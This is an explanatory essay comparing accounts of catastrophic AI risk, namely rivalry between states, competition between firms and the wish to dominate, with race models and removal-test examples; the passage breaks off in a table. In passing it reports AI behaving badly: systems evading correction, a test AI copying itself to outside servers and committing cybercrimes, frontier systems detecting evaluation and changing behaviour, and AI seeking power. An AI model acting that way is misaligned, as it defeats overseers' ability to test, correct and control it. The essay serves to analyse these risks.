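# Sources of catastrophic AI risk: rivalry between states, competition between firms and human drives compared

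## The three accounts and how they can be compared

Catastrophic AI risk is the possibility that advanced artificial intelligence will cause harm on the scale of many millions of deaths, or a lasting loss of human control over the future. The worry is mostly about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, and its successors. The usual milestone is artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that does most cognitive work at least as well as people. Some writers define AGI more strictly. *The Coming Wave* (2023), by DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman and Michael Bhaskar, reserves the term for AI that beats the smartest humans at every cognitive skill.

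Somebody could cause harm on this scale deliberately. It could also come from misalignment, where an AI system pursues aims its developers did not intend. When a weak system is misaligned, its developers notice and fix it. A strong one might evade correction, which could lead to loss of control, meaning that people can no longer correct or stop AI systems.

People who take catastrophic AI risk seriously disagree about where it comes from. Some point to rivalry between states, some to competition between firms, and some to lasting human drives such as the wish to dominate. The answer affects what people should do about the risk. For example, a treaty between the United States and China would help a great deal if the danger comes from rivalry between states, but rather little if two competing companies in California would have taken the same risks anyway.

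### The three accounts

The geopolitical account is the view that rivalry between states is the main source of the danger. Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on their giving, argues along these lines in its *Great power competition and transformative technologies report*, which describes technology competition between great powers as "a root driver of catastrophic risk". On this view, a government suspects that a rival will turn AI into a decisive military advantage, so it speeds up its own work. The two are then in a race, where arriving first brings an advantage and taking care slows a state down. Founders Pledge expects such competition to make governments paranoid about their rivals' intentions and to lead them to build secretive bureaucracies. Secrecy keeps outsiders from catching mistakes, and paranoid governments see a pause as surrender. Eventually an army fields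 a system that nobody has tested properly, and the system either escapes control or draws the state into a war it did not choose.

The account based on rivalry between states doesn't require any state to want conquest. The political scientist Kenneth Waltz argued in *The Origins of War in Neorealist Theory* (1988) that in crucial situations states care more about security than about power, and that a state which grows too strong may prompt others to arm against it. Scholars call this the security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes to protect itself make others less safe, so they respond in kind.

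The corporate account is the view that competition between firms for profit and market position is the main source of catastrophic AI risk. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), by Dan Hendrycks, Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Woodside of the Center for AI Safety, makes the argument. A firm that spends an extra half-year on testing may lose its customers to one that does not. Each firm therefore has a reason to put profits ahead of safety, to replace workers with AI, and to hand over more decisions to AI than it would if it had no competitors. Competitive pressure can push everyone into deploying unsafe systems "despite this being in no one's best interest". Economists would add that most of the damage is an externality, meaning harm from one actor's choice that falls on others, because the firm collects the revenue from an early release while the rest of the world bears most of the risk.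 The paper supports the corporate account only in part, since it describes military competition as well as commercial competition. A full proponent would also have to claim that commercial pressure matters more.

The human-drives account holds that lasting human motives, above all the desire to dominate, are the main source of catastrophic AI risk. Its classic statement is in Thomas Hobbes's *Leviathan* (1651), which describes men "taking pleasure in contemplating their own power in the acts of conquest", who keep conquering well beyond what their safety requires. Hobbes also thought that nature limits such people, because even the weakest can kill the strongest by a secret plot or by banding together with others. Extending his argument to AI takes only a short step, since a ruler whose soldiers, police and clerks are obedient machines has much less to fear from plots and alliances. On this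 account, a person who wants to dominate uses AI systems to replace everyone whose refusal could have stopped him, and establishes a rule that no one can end. Hendrycks and colleagues include the use of AI surveillance and censorship to concentrate power irreversibly among the malicious uses they fear, and they count a permanent dystopia, like extinction, as an existential catastrophe.

### Hobbes and Waltz on the causes of war

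Hobbes found "three principal causes of quarrel" in the nature of man. Competition makes people attack for gain. Diffidence, by which he meant distrust, makes them attack for safety. Glory makes them attack for reputation, sometimes over "a word, a smile, a different opinion". These causes correspond only loosely to firms, states and ambitious leaders, though the match works as a memory aid. Competition in *Leviathan* is violent plunder of other men's families and cattle, which is very different from competing for market share. Hobbes put all three causes in human nature but held that they lead to general war only where people lack a common power to keep them in awe. Sovereigns have no such power above them, so he described kings as living permanently "in the state and posture of gladiators". Defenders of both the human-drives account and the geopolitical account can therefore cite him.

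Hobbes also explained how the motives reinforce one another. He thought most people would be glad to live quietly within modest bounds, but a few enjoy conquest for its own sake and keep gaining power. Anyone who only defends against them will eventually lose, so the majority has to expand as well. The few who enjoy conquest thus make the rest afraid, and that fear causes most of the fighting.

Three centuries later, Waltz sorted the literature on the causes of war by where each writer had placed the main cause. *Man, the State, and War* (1959) covers human behaviour, the internal structure of states, and international anarchy, meaning the absence of any authority above states. Waltz called these three "images" of international politics. He uses Jonathan Swift as an example of the first. Swift thought that the impulse that makes a jilted bully smash windows also makes a great prince raise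 armies. If Swift was right, Waltz remarks in the introduction, then the reasons princes give for their wars are mere rationalizations. The strong form of the human-drives account makes the same claim about talk of national security and shareholder value.

Waltz thought that an innate lust for power could not be a sufficient cause of war, and he put more weight on anarchy, the lack of any authority over states. An essay published by E-International Relations identifies his main thesis as "wars occur because there is nothing to prevent them" and examines whether anarchy causes wars or only permits them. *Understanding Man, the State, and War* (2009), a journal article on Waltz's book, finds conceptual and logical errors in his reasoning and traces them partly to the deeper problem of integrating the three images. Comparing accounts of AI risk raises the same problem. One person's ambition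 could set off a disaster that anarchy permitted, and both accounts would then help explain it.

The parallel with Waltz fails for firms. His middle category is the internal make-up of states, such as whether a country is democratic or socialist, and it includes businesses only as an influence on government. This does little harm in a theory of war, because companies do not declare wars, but AI companies build the dangerous systems themselves and decide when to release them. They compete with one another much as Waltz's states do, yet courts and legislatures could restrain them, while states have no such authority above them. An argument that moves from "states cannot trust each other" to "firms cannot trust each other" therefore needs an extra premise about why the law does not restrain firms.

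Another difference is that somebody decides to start a war, or at least to mobilise, while an AI catastrophe could result from many ordinary decisions to ship a product, none of them made with harm in mind.

### Suleyman's list

Suleyman draws on all three accounts without choosing between them. According to Readingraphics' *Book Summary*, his chapter on "unstoppable incentives" lists five forces behind new technology: geopolitical competition, profit, an open research culture, global challenges, and ego. Suleyman and Bhaskar conclude that scores of state and non-state actors "will race ahead" whatever regulators do, and will take risks that affect everyone.

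Mustafa Suleyman hints at a ranking. SuperSummary's study guide to his book *The Coming Wave* quotes him calling profit "perhaps the most persistent, entrenched, dispersed incentive of all". The guide also reports that he thinks people underrate ego, meaning that scientists and technologists crave recognition, success and glory, and want to push boundaries despite the consequences. This is closer to Hobbes's glory than to domination. A researcher who wants to be first with a discovery may not want to rule anyone, so vanity in AI laboratories is weak evidence for the human-drives account in its usual form.

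Two items on the list fit none of the three accounts. Researchers publish because their profession rewards publication, and many people want better technology because they hope it will help with climate change or food shortages. In Suleyman's view, these motives push the technology forward even though they are decent.

One of Suleyman's examples also shows how hard it is to separate the forces. In 2017 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player of the board game Go, in Wuzhen. Suleyman calls the defeat a "Sputnik moment" for China, which then announced a national strategy to lead the world in AI by 2030. If he is right about the effect, a company's research demonstration helped start a contest between governments. He also thinks that states bring about an arms race by assuming their rivals are already in one.

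### Three meanings of "source"

Part of the disagreement may be about wording, because "the source of the danger" can mean at least three things: why anyone builds dangerous AI at all, why they build it carelessly, or why someone would use it to do harm. The incentives Suleyman describes mostly concern why people build it, while the competitive pressures Hendrycks and colleagues describe bear more on why they build it carelessly.

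People can cause harm deliberately for reasons unrelated to profit or rivalry between states. Hendrycks and his co-authors open their discussion of malicious use with Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult whose members released a poisonous vapour on the Tokyo subway in March 1995, killing 13 people and injuring 5,800. The cult wanted to bring about the end of the world. If a similar group had access to a commercial AI system that could help design a pathogen, the corporate account might be entirely right about why the system exists and why its safeguards are thin, but it would not explain why anyone would want to kill strangers with it.

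Each account is stronger on some of these questions than on others. State rivalry can explain building, haste and deliberate use, since governments build weapons, hurry to do so, and sometimes use them. Commercial competition explains building and haste quite well but is weaker on deliberate use, because firms seldom profit from mass death. The wish to dominate is strongest on deliberate use. It explains haste less well, because a would-be tyrant has good reason to make sure his machines obey him.

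Hendrycks and colleagues divide the causes differently, into intentional, structural, accidental and internal. They use "accidental" for failures inside organisations, like those behind Chernobyl and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, and "internal" for the difficulty of controlling a system more intelligent than its makers. Neither is a motive, so any comparison of motives has to allow for some danger that none of the three accounts covers.

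### The removal test

The three accounts can be compared by asking how much of the danger would remain if one motive disappeared and the other two stayed. The motive has to disappear in everyone because, as Hendrycks and colleagues point out, when many people have access to a dangerous technology, one of them is enough to cause a disaster. Removing the motive from most of the world's would-be tyrants might therefore change very little.

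An invented case shows how the test works and where it can mislead. Two neighbouring states each have one large AI firm, and both firms have nearly finished a powerful system. The chance of a catastrophic loss of control is 10% if they release without a year of testing and 2% if they test first. The firms want to skip the year because the first to release will take the market, and the governments want them to skip it because each government fears the other. One of the two presidents would also like to use such a system to rule both countries permanently, and has a 3% chance of succeeding whether or not the system is tested. If the two disasters are mutually exclusive, the total chance of catastrophe without testing is 13%.

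How much each motive matters depends on whether the law requires testing. Suppose first that neither country requires it, so that pressure from either the market or the government is enough to make a firm skip the year of testing. Then suppose that both countries require it, and that a firm can skip it only if the firm asks for a waiver for commercial reasons and its government grants one for military reasons.

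| Motive removed | Danger left if either pressure is enough | Danger left if both pressures are needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13% | 13% |
| State rivalry | 13% | 5% |
| Competition between firms | 13% | 5% |
| Both of these | 5% | 5% |
| The wish to dominate | 10% | 10% |
| All three | 2% | 2% |

Without the law, removing only state rivalry or only competition between firms saves nothing, because the one that remains keeps the risk just as high. Together they account for 8 of the 13 points. With the law in place, removing either one saves the full 8 points. The three separate savings are then 8, 8 and 3 points, which add up to 19, more than the total of 13. The results therefore can't be read as shares of the total, and it is worth removing motives in pairs as well as singly. The last 2% remains in every row because the firms still build the system, perhaps to develop medicines, and testing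 does not catch everything.

Hobbes's point about fear complicates the test. Suppose that the whole rivalry between these two states exists because the neighbours of one president fear him and his own generals fear how those neighbours will respond. Taken strictly, the test removes his ambition but keeps the rivalry, and the danger remains at 10%. But if the fear fades along with its cause, then under the law no government grants a waiver, both firms test, and the danger falls to 2%. The 10% figure reflects only the direct effect of removing ambition, while the 2% figure also includes the effect of removing the fear it causes in others. A defender of the human-drives account will reasonably ask for the 2% figure.

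Nobody can remove a motive from a real situation and see what happens. The closest substitutes are mathematical models in which a motive is set to zero, experiments that vary people's incentives, and historical episodes in which one of the motives was weak or missing.

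## The argument for each account and the strongest reply

A model or a historical episode can count against an account only if it contradicts one of the account's premises. It therefore helps to list each account's premises before turning to the evidence, and to ask which is most likely to be false. Each of the three lists supports only the conclusion that its motive is a serious source of danger. Anyone who thinks that motive is the main source also has to show that the other two matter less.

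### Rivalry between states

1. No authority stands above states that could enforce their agreements or come to a victim's rescue.
2. A state cannot verify what its rivals intend, so it has to prepare for the worst.
3. The first state to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people in almost every field, might gain a lead that no rival could ever overturn.
4. Building such a system carefully takes longer than building it carelessly.
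5. So even a state that wants only to be safe has a reason to cut corners, and it knows that its rivals have the same reason.
6. If states cut corners on superintelligence, a catastrophe becomes much more likely.

Athens and Sparta already faced the problems of anarchy and distrust, but the permanent lead in premise 3 is new. In earlier arms races, the state that fell behind could usually catch up. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, only four years after the United States. If a lead in superintelligence lasts forever, a state that waits to find out whether its rival is peaceful may fall behind with no chance of catching up.

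Waltz thought that states mainly want security. Maurizio Tinnirello's chapter *Offensive Realism and the Insecure Structure of the International System* (2019) starts from a harsher theory, offensive realism, which holds that a state can never tell how much power will be enough, so it keeps trying to become the strongest. John Mearsheimer, the best-known offensive realist, thought that no state could dominate the whole world, largely because armies have trouble crossing oceans. Superintelligence might remove that limit. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites Tinnirello for the idea that a state with a decisive lead could replace anarchy with hierarchy.

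Which version is right matters for policy. If states only want to be safe, inspections that prove nobody is building superintelligence might satisfy them. If they want supremacy, the leading state will refuse inspections because it expects to win.

Premises 5 and 6 are in tension. If haste makes a catastrophe likely, it endangers the state that wins the race along with everyone else, so a government that wants to be safe should not hurry. The argument therefore holds only if leaders underestimate the chance that superintelligence will escape their control, or fear defeat so much that they accept that chance.

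Hendrycks and colleagues give an example of such dread. Military leaders estimate that making their weapons more autonomous brings a 10% chance of losing control of superhuman AI, while holding back brings a 99% chance of losing a war, and they may well choose the 10%. If autonomy removed the risk of defeat, that choice would make sense for anyone who considers extinction less than 9.9 times as bad as defeat (0.99 divided by 0.10). A leader who counted every human life equally would have to expect defeat to kill more than a tenth of humanity before accepting the gamble. One who cares mostly about his own nation, or his own power, would accept it at a much lower death toll. Leaders have run risks on this scale before. President Kennedy reportedly put the chance of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis at between one in three and one in two.

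Rendall and colleagues worry first that an AI race between states could lead to war. Governments can count planes and missiles, but they cannot count AI in the same way, and tests of its abilities are imprecise, so two governments could both believe they would win. A race also speeds up the automation of warfare and leaves less time for decisions in a crisis. Weaker states that are losing ground might hand nuclear launch decisions to machines, and the Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent for this. A state that saw its rival's AI rapidly improving itself might also attack before the rival's lead became decisive.

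Rendall and his co-authors doubt that anyone would start such a preventive war today, because policymakers tend to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction and the two leading countries both have nuclear weapons. But disbelief protects against war only as long as it lasts, and it also makes governments careless about loss of control, the danger that worries the authors most. A race takes time and money away from making AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend. It also encourages secrecy and makes it harder for American and Chinese researchers to work on that problem together.

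Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, drew the opposite lesson from much the same premises in his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024). He feared that a dictatorship with superintelligence could make its rule permanent, so he argued that the free world must win. He also thought a comfortable lead would make the world safer. Unlike a country level with its rival, one that was two years ahead could pause for six months of safety work without falling behind, and could negotiate international safety rules from a position of strength.

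Rendall and colleagues think the fear of permanent dictatorship is reasonable, but the plan for an American monopoly on superintelligence is not. Such a monopoly could serve a dictator inside the United States. The plan also requires that China not start a war as the American lead grows, and that it then either accept American terms or have its government removed without intolerable harm. Finally, Washington would have to use its lead to work on safety, and Rendall and colleagues see little sign that the Trump administration cares whether superintelligence would have the right aims.

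Racing may also fail to lengthen the lead. Suppose the United States is 24 months from superintelligence and China is 36 months away, a lead of 12 months. If the United States halves its time and China does not speed up, the lead grows to 24 months. If China also halves its time, the Americans arrive after 12 months and the Chinese after 18, and the lead shrinks to 6. Aschenbrenner's plan works only if the United States can speed up without China doing the same, which is one reason he so heavily stressed protecting American laboratories from spies.

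Rendall and his co-authors recommend sharing safety research instead. No state benefits when a rival loses control of a superintelligence. Similarly, the United States would not have benefited from an unauthorised Soviet missile launch, so during the Cold War it shared information with Moscow about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. The parallel is good but incomplete, because a lock on a warhead doesn't make it more destructive, whereas a method that makes AI obey its owners also makes it more useful to them, including for purposes that their rivals fear.

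Premise 2 is the weakest, particularly the step from "we cannot verify their intentions" to "we must prepare for the worst". States do not treat every other state this way. The political scientist Alexander Wendt pointed out in 1995 that 500 British nuclear weapons threaten the United States less than 5 North Korean ones. Anarchy is the same in both cases, so it cannot explain the difference. States judge who is a threat based on history, ideology and habit, so people could judge differently.

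This reply has some support in the case of AI. Rendall and colleagues see little of the secrecy and technology control that marked the nuclear arms race, and they think it is far from clear that China is trying to reach superintelligence first. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that the story of a Chinese race for superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Technology companies do much of the lobbying. If he is right, some of the rivalry between states is a by-product of competition between firms, and the corporate account explains that part.

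Defenders of the geopolitical account have two answers. The first is Suleyman's point that believing in a race can start one, and Rendall and his co-authors themselves warn that China may feel forced to join. The second is that the United States can live with British nuclear weapons partly because it would have time to respond if Britain turned hostile, whereas a permanent lead would leave other countries no such time. Even a French government on good terms with the United States today might therefore wonder whether it wants an American superintelligence.

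That second answer depends on premise 3. James Fearon, another political scientist, argues that countermeasures could protect a nuclear deterrent even against superintelligence, and other analysts expect espionage to erase any lead quickly. If they are right, coming second would be unpleasant but survivable. Still, governments act on what they believe, and a mistaken belief in a permanent lead would cause the same haste as a correct one. The argument is therefore strong for two states that already distrust each other and think the first to reach superintelligence wins everything, but it does not show that anarchy alone puts them in that position.

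### Competition between firms

1. A firm that releases a powerful AI system early keeps most of the gain.
2. If the system causes a catastrophe, other people bear nearly all of the loss.
3. Precautions against catastrophe cost time and money.
4. A firm that takes more precautions than its competitors loses business to them.
5. Nothing else makes firms pay for the risks they impose.
6. So firms take much greater risks than they would if they bore the whole loss.

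Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield argue in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) that competition can lead AI companies to spend less on safety than is good for society, even though the companies might all be better off if they all spent more. Whether this is a prisoner's dilemma depends on the payoffs. A company is more likely to spend enough on safety if it trusts the others to do so, shares in the benefits of cooperating, and would lose little if a competitor did not cooperate. So the pressure to underspend can vary a good deal between markets.

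Some invented numbers show how large the externality could be. Suppose a catastrophe kills 10 million people. At $10 million per life, roughly the figure American regulators use to weigh safety rules, the loss is $100 trillion. The owners of a company worth $1 trillion can lose at most $1 trillion, or 1% of the total. If an extra half-year of testing would lower the chance of the catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points, it is worth $100 billion to the world but at most $1 billion to the owners.

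A monopolist would also ignore 99% of the loss, but competition makes waiting more expensive. Suppose the new system will earn $20 billion. A monopolist that waits half a year collects the same money later, which at 5% annual interest costs it about $500 million. That is less than $1 billion, so it tests. A company with a close rival might permanently lose half of the $20 billion by waiting, so it releases the system without testing.

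Competition makes the difference in this case, but it would not if the testing lowered the chance of catastrophe by only one in ten thousand. The testing would then be worth $10 billion to the world but only $100 million to the owners, and the monopolist would skip it too. The cause would be the pursuit of profit under limited liability, which leaves owners bearing only a small fraction of the loss, and ending the race between firms would not change that.

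Hendrycks and colleagues also support premise 4 with an argument about selection. Cautious developers give an advantage to less scrupulous ones, so over time the market fills with companies that hurry, whatever their employees believe. They point to OpenAI, which began as a nonprofit in 2015 and adopted a "capped-profit" structure in 2019 because it needed capital to keep up with richer rivals. Employees who cared about safety later left to found Anthropic, which in turn became convinced that it had to sell products. Hendrycks and colleagues expect that an existential catastrophe, if one happens, will most likely come from military and commercial AI races that nobody managed to stop.

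Premise 5, that nothing else penalizes firms, is the weakest and is false as stated. Customers leave, newspapers write damaging stories, and courts award damages. The reply to the corporate account is that these penalties already give firms a strong reason to be careful.

How strongly the market rewards a firm for preventing accidents depends on the type of accident. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) reviews the economics of accidents and separates those that hurt a firm's customers from those that hurt third parties. Customers will pay more for a product that is less likely to hurt them, so the market rewards care even without lawsuits. For example, a company that stopped chatbots from inventing facts would gain a large advantage, and AI companies surely spend a lot of money trying. Third parties can't take their business elsewhere because they aren't customers, so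 the law has to provide most of the incentive to protect them.

The industrial disasters that Hendrycks and colleagues blame on competitive pressure include some that killed a product's users and some that killed outsiders. Ford planned to design and build the Pinto in only 25 months, and sold it with a fuel tank that could explode in a rear collision. Boeing hurried an updated airliner to market to keep up with Airbus, and two crashes killed 346 people. Both companies' products killed people who used them, and a jury found Ford liable. At Bhopal in India in 1984, gas from a pesticide plant killed thousands of people and injured up to half a million, who had never brought the plant's owner any business. An AI catastrophe would look more like Bhopal. In one of Trout's own examples, an AI system that its developer is still testing, and that has no customers yet, copies itself to outside servers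 and commits serious cybercrimes.

Defenders of the corporate account can therefore concede that premise 5 is false for ordinary accidents but maintain it for rare and extreme ones. A customer may notice which of two chatbots invents more facts, but nobody can tell from using them which is more likely to cause a disaster once in a thousand years of operation, so precautions against that disaster bring in no sales. The threat of a damaged reputation is also a weak deterrent, since it matters most to a company that expects to keep selling to people who remember what it did. And a disaster at one company would hurt the whole industry's reputation, as the Three Mile Island accident hurt that of nuclear power, so each company has less reason to prevent one than if it alone suffered.

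Lawsuits fail for the simpler reason that a company cannot pay more than it has. Trout estimates that a commercial insurer could feasibly cover at most about $20 billion. He finds that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft could easily pay damages of that size, while many of the AI start-ups, judging by their finances in mid-2025, could not. He concludes, to his own surprise, that inability to pay is not the industry's main problem. That seems right for a loss of $20 billion, but the loss in the earlier example was 5,000 times as large, and no company could come close to paying it.

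Even below that level, a young company may have more urgent worries. Trout draws on a model by the economists Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric, in which a firm can fail by earning too little or by losing a lawsuit. A firm that mostly fears lawsuits may take more care than is efficient, while one that mostly fears low earnings takes even less care than its limited assets would suggest. Start-ups that burn through their investors' money to gain market share clearly have more to fear from low earnings. In a 2023 internal email quoted by Hendrycks and his co-authors, a Microsoft executive wrote that stopping to worry about "things that can be fixed later" would be an "absolutely fatal error". This is sensible advice for most software, but not when a failure could leave nobody able to fix it.

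The support for all this is mostly theoretical. The best empirical evidence Trout reports comes from studies of environmental damage, which found strong signs that firms take less care when they could not pay for the harm, and that compulsory insurance can help. He wants a similar requirement for AI developers, though he accepts that nobody can commercially insure against extinction. His remedy calls for some caution because he works for a company that underwrites AI risks, although the company did not fund the research.

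Precautions against small disasters might also protect against large ones, which would strengthen the reply. Trout expects this to the extent that the two kinds of risk are correlated. A company that learns to stop its systems from breaking into other people's computers has presumably learned something about keeping control of them. But this depends on visible failures being representative of the dangerous ones. Rendall and colleagues report that frontier systems can often detect when somebody is testing them and sometimes change their behaviour in response. A company could therefore fix every fault it sees without discovering the most dangerous one.

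The law could close the gap by requiring tests that the market does not reward. But critics of AI regulation, including the Trump administration, cite the risk of losing ground to competitors abroad. The corporate account therefore depends partly on the geopolitical one to explain why governments leave firms free to race.

### The wish to dominate and other drives

1. Some people want power over others for its own sake, and no amount of it satisfies them.
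2. Such people reach the top of states and firms more often than their numbers would suggest.
3. Until now every ruler has depended on soldiers, officials and workers who could refuse to obey.
4. AI could do the work of all these people and would obey its owner.
5. So AI gives those who want to dominate a chance at permanent rule over everyone else, and some of them will take it.

Hans Morgenthau, a founder of realism in international relations, defended premise 1 in *Scientific Man vs. Power Politics* (1946). He distinguished selfishness from the lust for power. A selfish person wants food, shelter and safety, and can have enough of them. The lust for power concerns a person's rank among others, and Morgenthau thought it would end only when everyone else had submitted. His account is therefore more pessimistic than the geopolitical one, because two governments that want security can in principle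 both have it, while two people who each want to rule everyone cannot both succeed.

Bertrand Russell made a similar claim in *Power* (1938), where he treated the love of power as central to social life in the way energy is central to physics. He also argued for premise 2. The love of power is stronger in some people than in others, and those who lack it seldom do much to change the course of events. So even if the average person is no tyrant, the people whose decisions matter most are, as a rule, people who love power.

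Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, makes the case for premise 4 in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2015). He expects researchers to solve the technical problems of AI and considers the political dangers greater. He thinks AI is more likely to help a small group gain power over everyone else than to fight humanity, as it does in films. Military AI could let such a group rule by force without needing citizen soldiers to cooperate.

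Hibbard describes the danger with a formula. An AI system that serves several people can choose its actions so as to maximise

U = c₁u₁ + c₂u₂ + … + cₙuₙ,

where u₁ is the value that the first person places on an outcome, c₁ is the weight that the designers give to that person, and the weights add up to 1. Equal weights produce a system that serves everybody in the sum. A company might set the weights in proportion to the number of shares each person owns. In the extreme case, one person has a weight of 1 and everyone else has a weight of 0. The system then works exactly as its designers intended, and people other than its owner count only if the owner happens to care about them. Better methods of controlling AI would not help here, since they make the system a more reliable servant of whoever sets the weights.

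Hibbard adds the idea of temptation to the accounts of Morgenthau and Russell. He expects AI to offer its owners wealth and power on a scale that nobody has had to refuse before, including the chance to be the dominant mind in our region of the universe for millions of years. He does not think that the people who control AI are monsters, and he remarks that Google's leaders seem decent, but he suspects that some of the very rich and powerful would see nothing wrong with accepting. He even worries that people who test advanced systems will realise that a system could serve their private purposes if they let it out. Still, he thinks the most likely outcome is that an intelligent elite will provide generously for everyone else.

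The desire to dominate is only one of the drives that lead people to build dangerous AI. Suleyman sees researchers chasing glory, which they can win without making anyone obey them but only if they are first, so the desire for glory explains haste well.

Curiosity is a different drive, and Hibbard is an example of it. As a child he lay awake wondering why anything exists. After ten chapters on the dangers of superintelligent machines, he says he wants humanity to build them largely because they might find the answer. He admits the resemblance to Adam and Eve, who also wanted forbidden knowledge, but sides with Galileo. Curiosity explains why a person who fears AI would build it anyway. It explains haste less well, because the universe can still be studied in fifty years, though a person who is curious now may not live that long.

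A few people hope that machines will succeed humanity. In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec looked forward to intelligent machines as our descendants. People who hold this view need not want power, fame or to hurt anyone, but their hopes include a lasting loss of human control, which others would call a catastrophe. Most proposals for making AI safe assume that developers want to stay in control and need help doing so. They would not work on a developer who doesn't want to stay in control.

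Premise 4 is uncertain because nobody knows whether such machines would obey their owners. Premise 1 is even weaker as part of an explanation, because it faces an objection that Waltz raised against every theory that traces war to human nature. He argued that if human nature caused the war of 1914, it must also have caused the peace of 1910. A constant cannot explain why something happens at one time and not at another. People wanted to dominate one another in 1750 and in 1950, when there was no danger of an AI catastrophe, so the wish to dominate cannot explain why that danger exists now.

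One answer is that the drive may be constant while technology makes it more dangerous. A man who wanted to rule the world in 1750 needed an army, whose soldiers could tire, desert or change sides. Russell saw in 1938 that machines were reducing this dependence. He imagined that a small group of experts who controlled aircraft, power stations and transport could rule while asking for almost nothing but submission. If temptation works as Hibbard thinks, technology also increases the number of people who act on the drive, since many who would never start a civil war might accept absolute power if a machine made it available without risk.

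Another answer is that selection can change the share of domineering people among the powerful even if their share of the population stays constant. Suppose that 1 person in 100 has the drive to dominate in a dangerous form, and that such people are 20 times as likely as others to reach high office. They would hold about 17% of high offices. If better institutions made them only twice as likely, the figure would fall to about 2%. Estimating the real advantage requires evidence about the personality of leaders, but the example shows that a constant human nature is compatible with large differences between countries and periods.

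Waltz could respond that both answers concede his point: if technology and institutions account for the variation, we should call them the cause. This is partly a dispute about what the word "cause" means. Oxygen doesn't explain why one house burned down and the house next door didn't, but the first house couldn't have burned without it. A motive passes the removal test if the catastrophe wouldn't happen without it, so a motive that is constant can easily pass.

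Waltz's objection still matters in practice, however. Governments cannot abolish the wish to dominate, so anyone persuaded by the human-drives account will end up working on the things that vary, such as who gets into office, who controls the most capable systems, and how many people have to agree before those systems act.

The AI pioneer Yann LeCun and the psychologist Steven Pinker have both argued that people who fear AI are confusing intelligence with the desire to dominate. In their view, evolution gave that desire to humans and some other social animals, but engineers have no reason to build it into a machine. This may be too hasty, because, as Rendall and colleagues note, more power and resources would help a system achieve almost any goal, so it could seek them without any desire to dominate. Even if LeCun and Pinker are right about machines, the people who own the machines could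 still want to rule, and a very capable machine with no ambitions of its own would be an ideal tool for doing so.

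## What mathematical models of races show

Researchers can set a motive to zero only after turning it into a number, and very different motives can become the same number.

### Cutting safety to win

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, which is the probability that its AI turns out safe. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety level wins. A team gets 1 if it wins and its AI is safe, 0 if the winner's AI causes a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins and the rival's AI is safe. Here e is the level of enmity between teams, ranging from 0, where a team doesn't care who wins, to 1, where it considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

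Take two teams that know each other's capabilities, with one ahead by d. If the leader chooses safety level s, the laggard can win only by going below s − d. Winning that way is worth almost s − d to the laggard, while losing is worth s(1 − e). The laggard therefore overtakes whenever s − d is greater than s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > d/e. The leader wants as much safety as it can have without losing the race, so it settles at

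s = d/e, or at 1 if d/e is greater than 1.

With a lead of 0.2 and e = 1, the leader's safety level is 0.2, which leaves an 80% chance of disaster. If e falls to 0.4, safety rises to 0.5, and if e falls to 0.2, safety reaches 1 and the danger disappears. When e = 0.4 and the leader chooses 0.5, the laggard can win only with a safety level below 0.3, so winning is worth just under 0.3 to it. Losing is worth 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, so it has no reason to overtake. If the leader chose 0.6 instead, winning would be worth almost 0.4 to the laggard and losing only 0.36. The laggard would then overtake, and the resulting AI would have a safety level below 0.4.

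The formula is the same whatever the source of the enmity. A government that expects the winner to disarm it, a company that expects to lose its customers and a leader who hates his rival all have a high e. Because only relative payoffs matter, fear and ambition can produce the same e. A frightened president might value his own side's safe victory at 50 and the rival's at 5. An ambitious one might value his own side's at 500 and the rival's at a tolerable 50. If both value a disaster at 0, both have an e of 0.9 and will compromise safety equally.

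The removal test gives odd results here too. Suppose fear of conquest contributes 0.3 to e, lost profit 0.5 and hatred 0.2, so that e is 1, and the lead is again 0.2. Removing hatred alone raises the leader's safety from 0.2 to 0.25, removing fear alone raises it to about 0.29, and removing lost profit alone raises it to 0.4. Removing both fear and lost profit raises it to 1.

In *Racing to the precipice*, more enmity or more teams can each make a disaster more likely, especially when taking risks matters more than skill. Armstrong and colleagues also found, to their surprise, that teams run greater risks when they know more about one another. For example, suppose that enmity, e, is 1 and that each of two teams has a capability equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. If neither team knows any capability, even its own, then trimming its safety level by 0.01 raises its chance of winning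 by about 0.01. At a common safety level s, the team gains 0.01 × s from the trim and loses 0.01 × ½, because it wins only half the time. The gain and loss are equal at s = ½, which makes the chance of disaster 50%. If everyone knows both capabilities, the leader's safety equals its lead, which averages one third, so the chance of disaster is 67%. The risk is higher because a leader that knows its rival is right behind it cuts its safety to almost nothing. With five teams, the figures are 80% and 83%.

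This result depends on each team choosing its safety level once and for all. A team cannot watch a rival cut corners and respond.

### Is it a prisoner's dilemma?

People often describe the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. If that is right, players will break promises of restraint unless somebody enforces them. The main alternative is a stag hunt, named after a story in which two hunters can catch a stag only together but either can catch a hare alone. In a stag hunt, each player wants to do what the other does, whether that is racing or holding back, so mutual restraint is stable once both expect it.

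In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) start with the payoffs as supporters of racing see them, then change one number for each of their arguments against racing. They mostly have states in mind. Only the ranking of the numbers within each row matters.

| Argument added | Both hold back | Race alone | Hold back alone | Both race | Resulting game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
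| None (the case for racing) | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 | Prisoner's dilemma |
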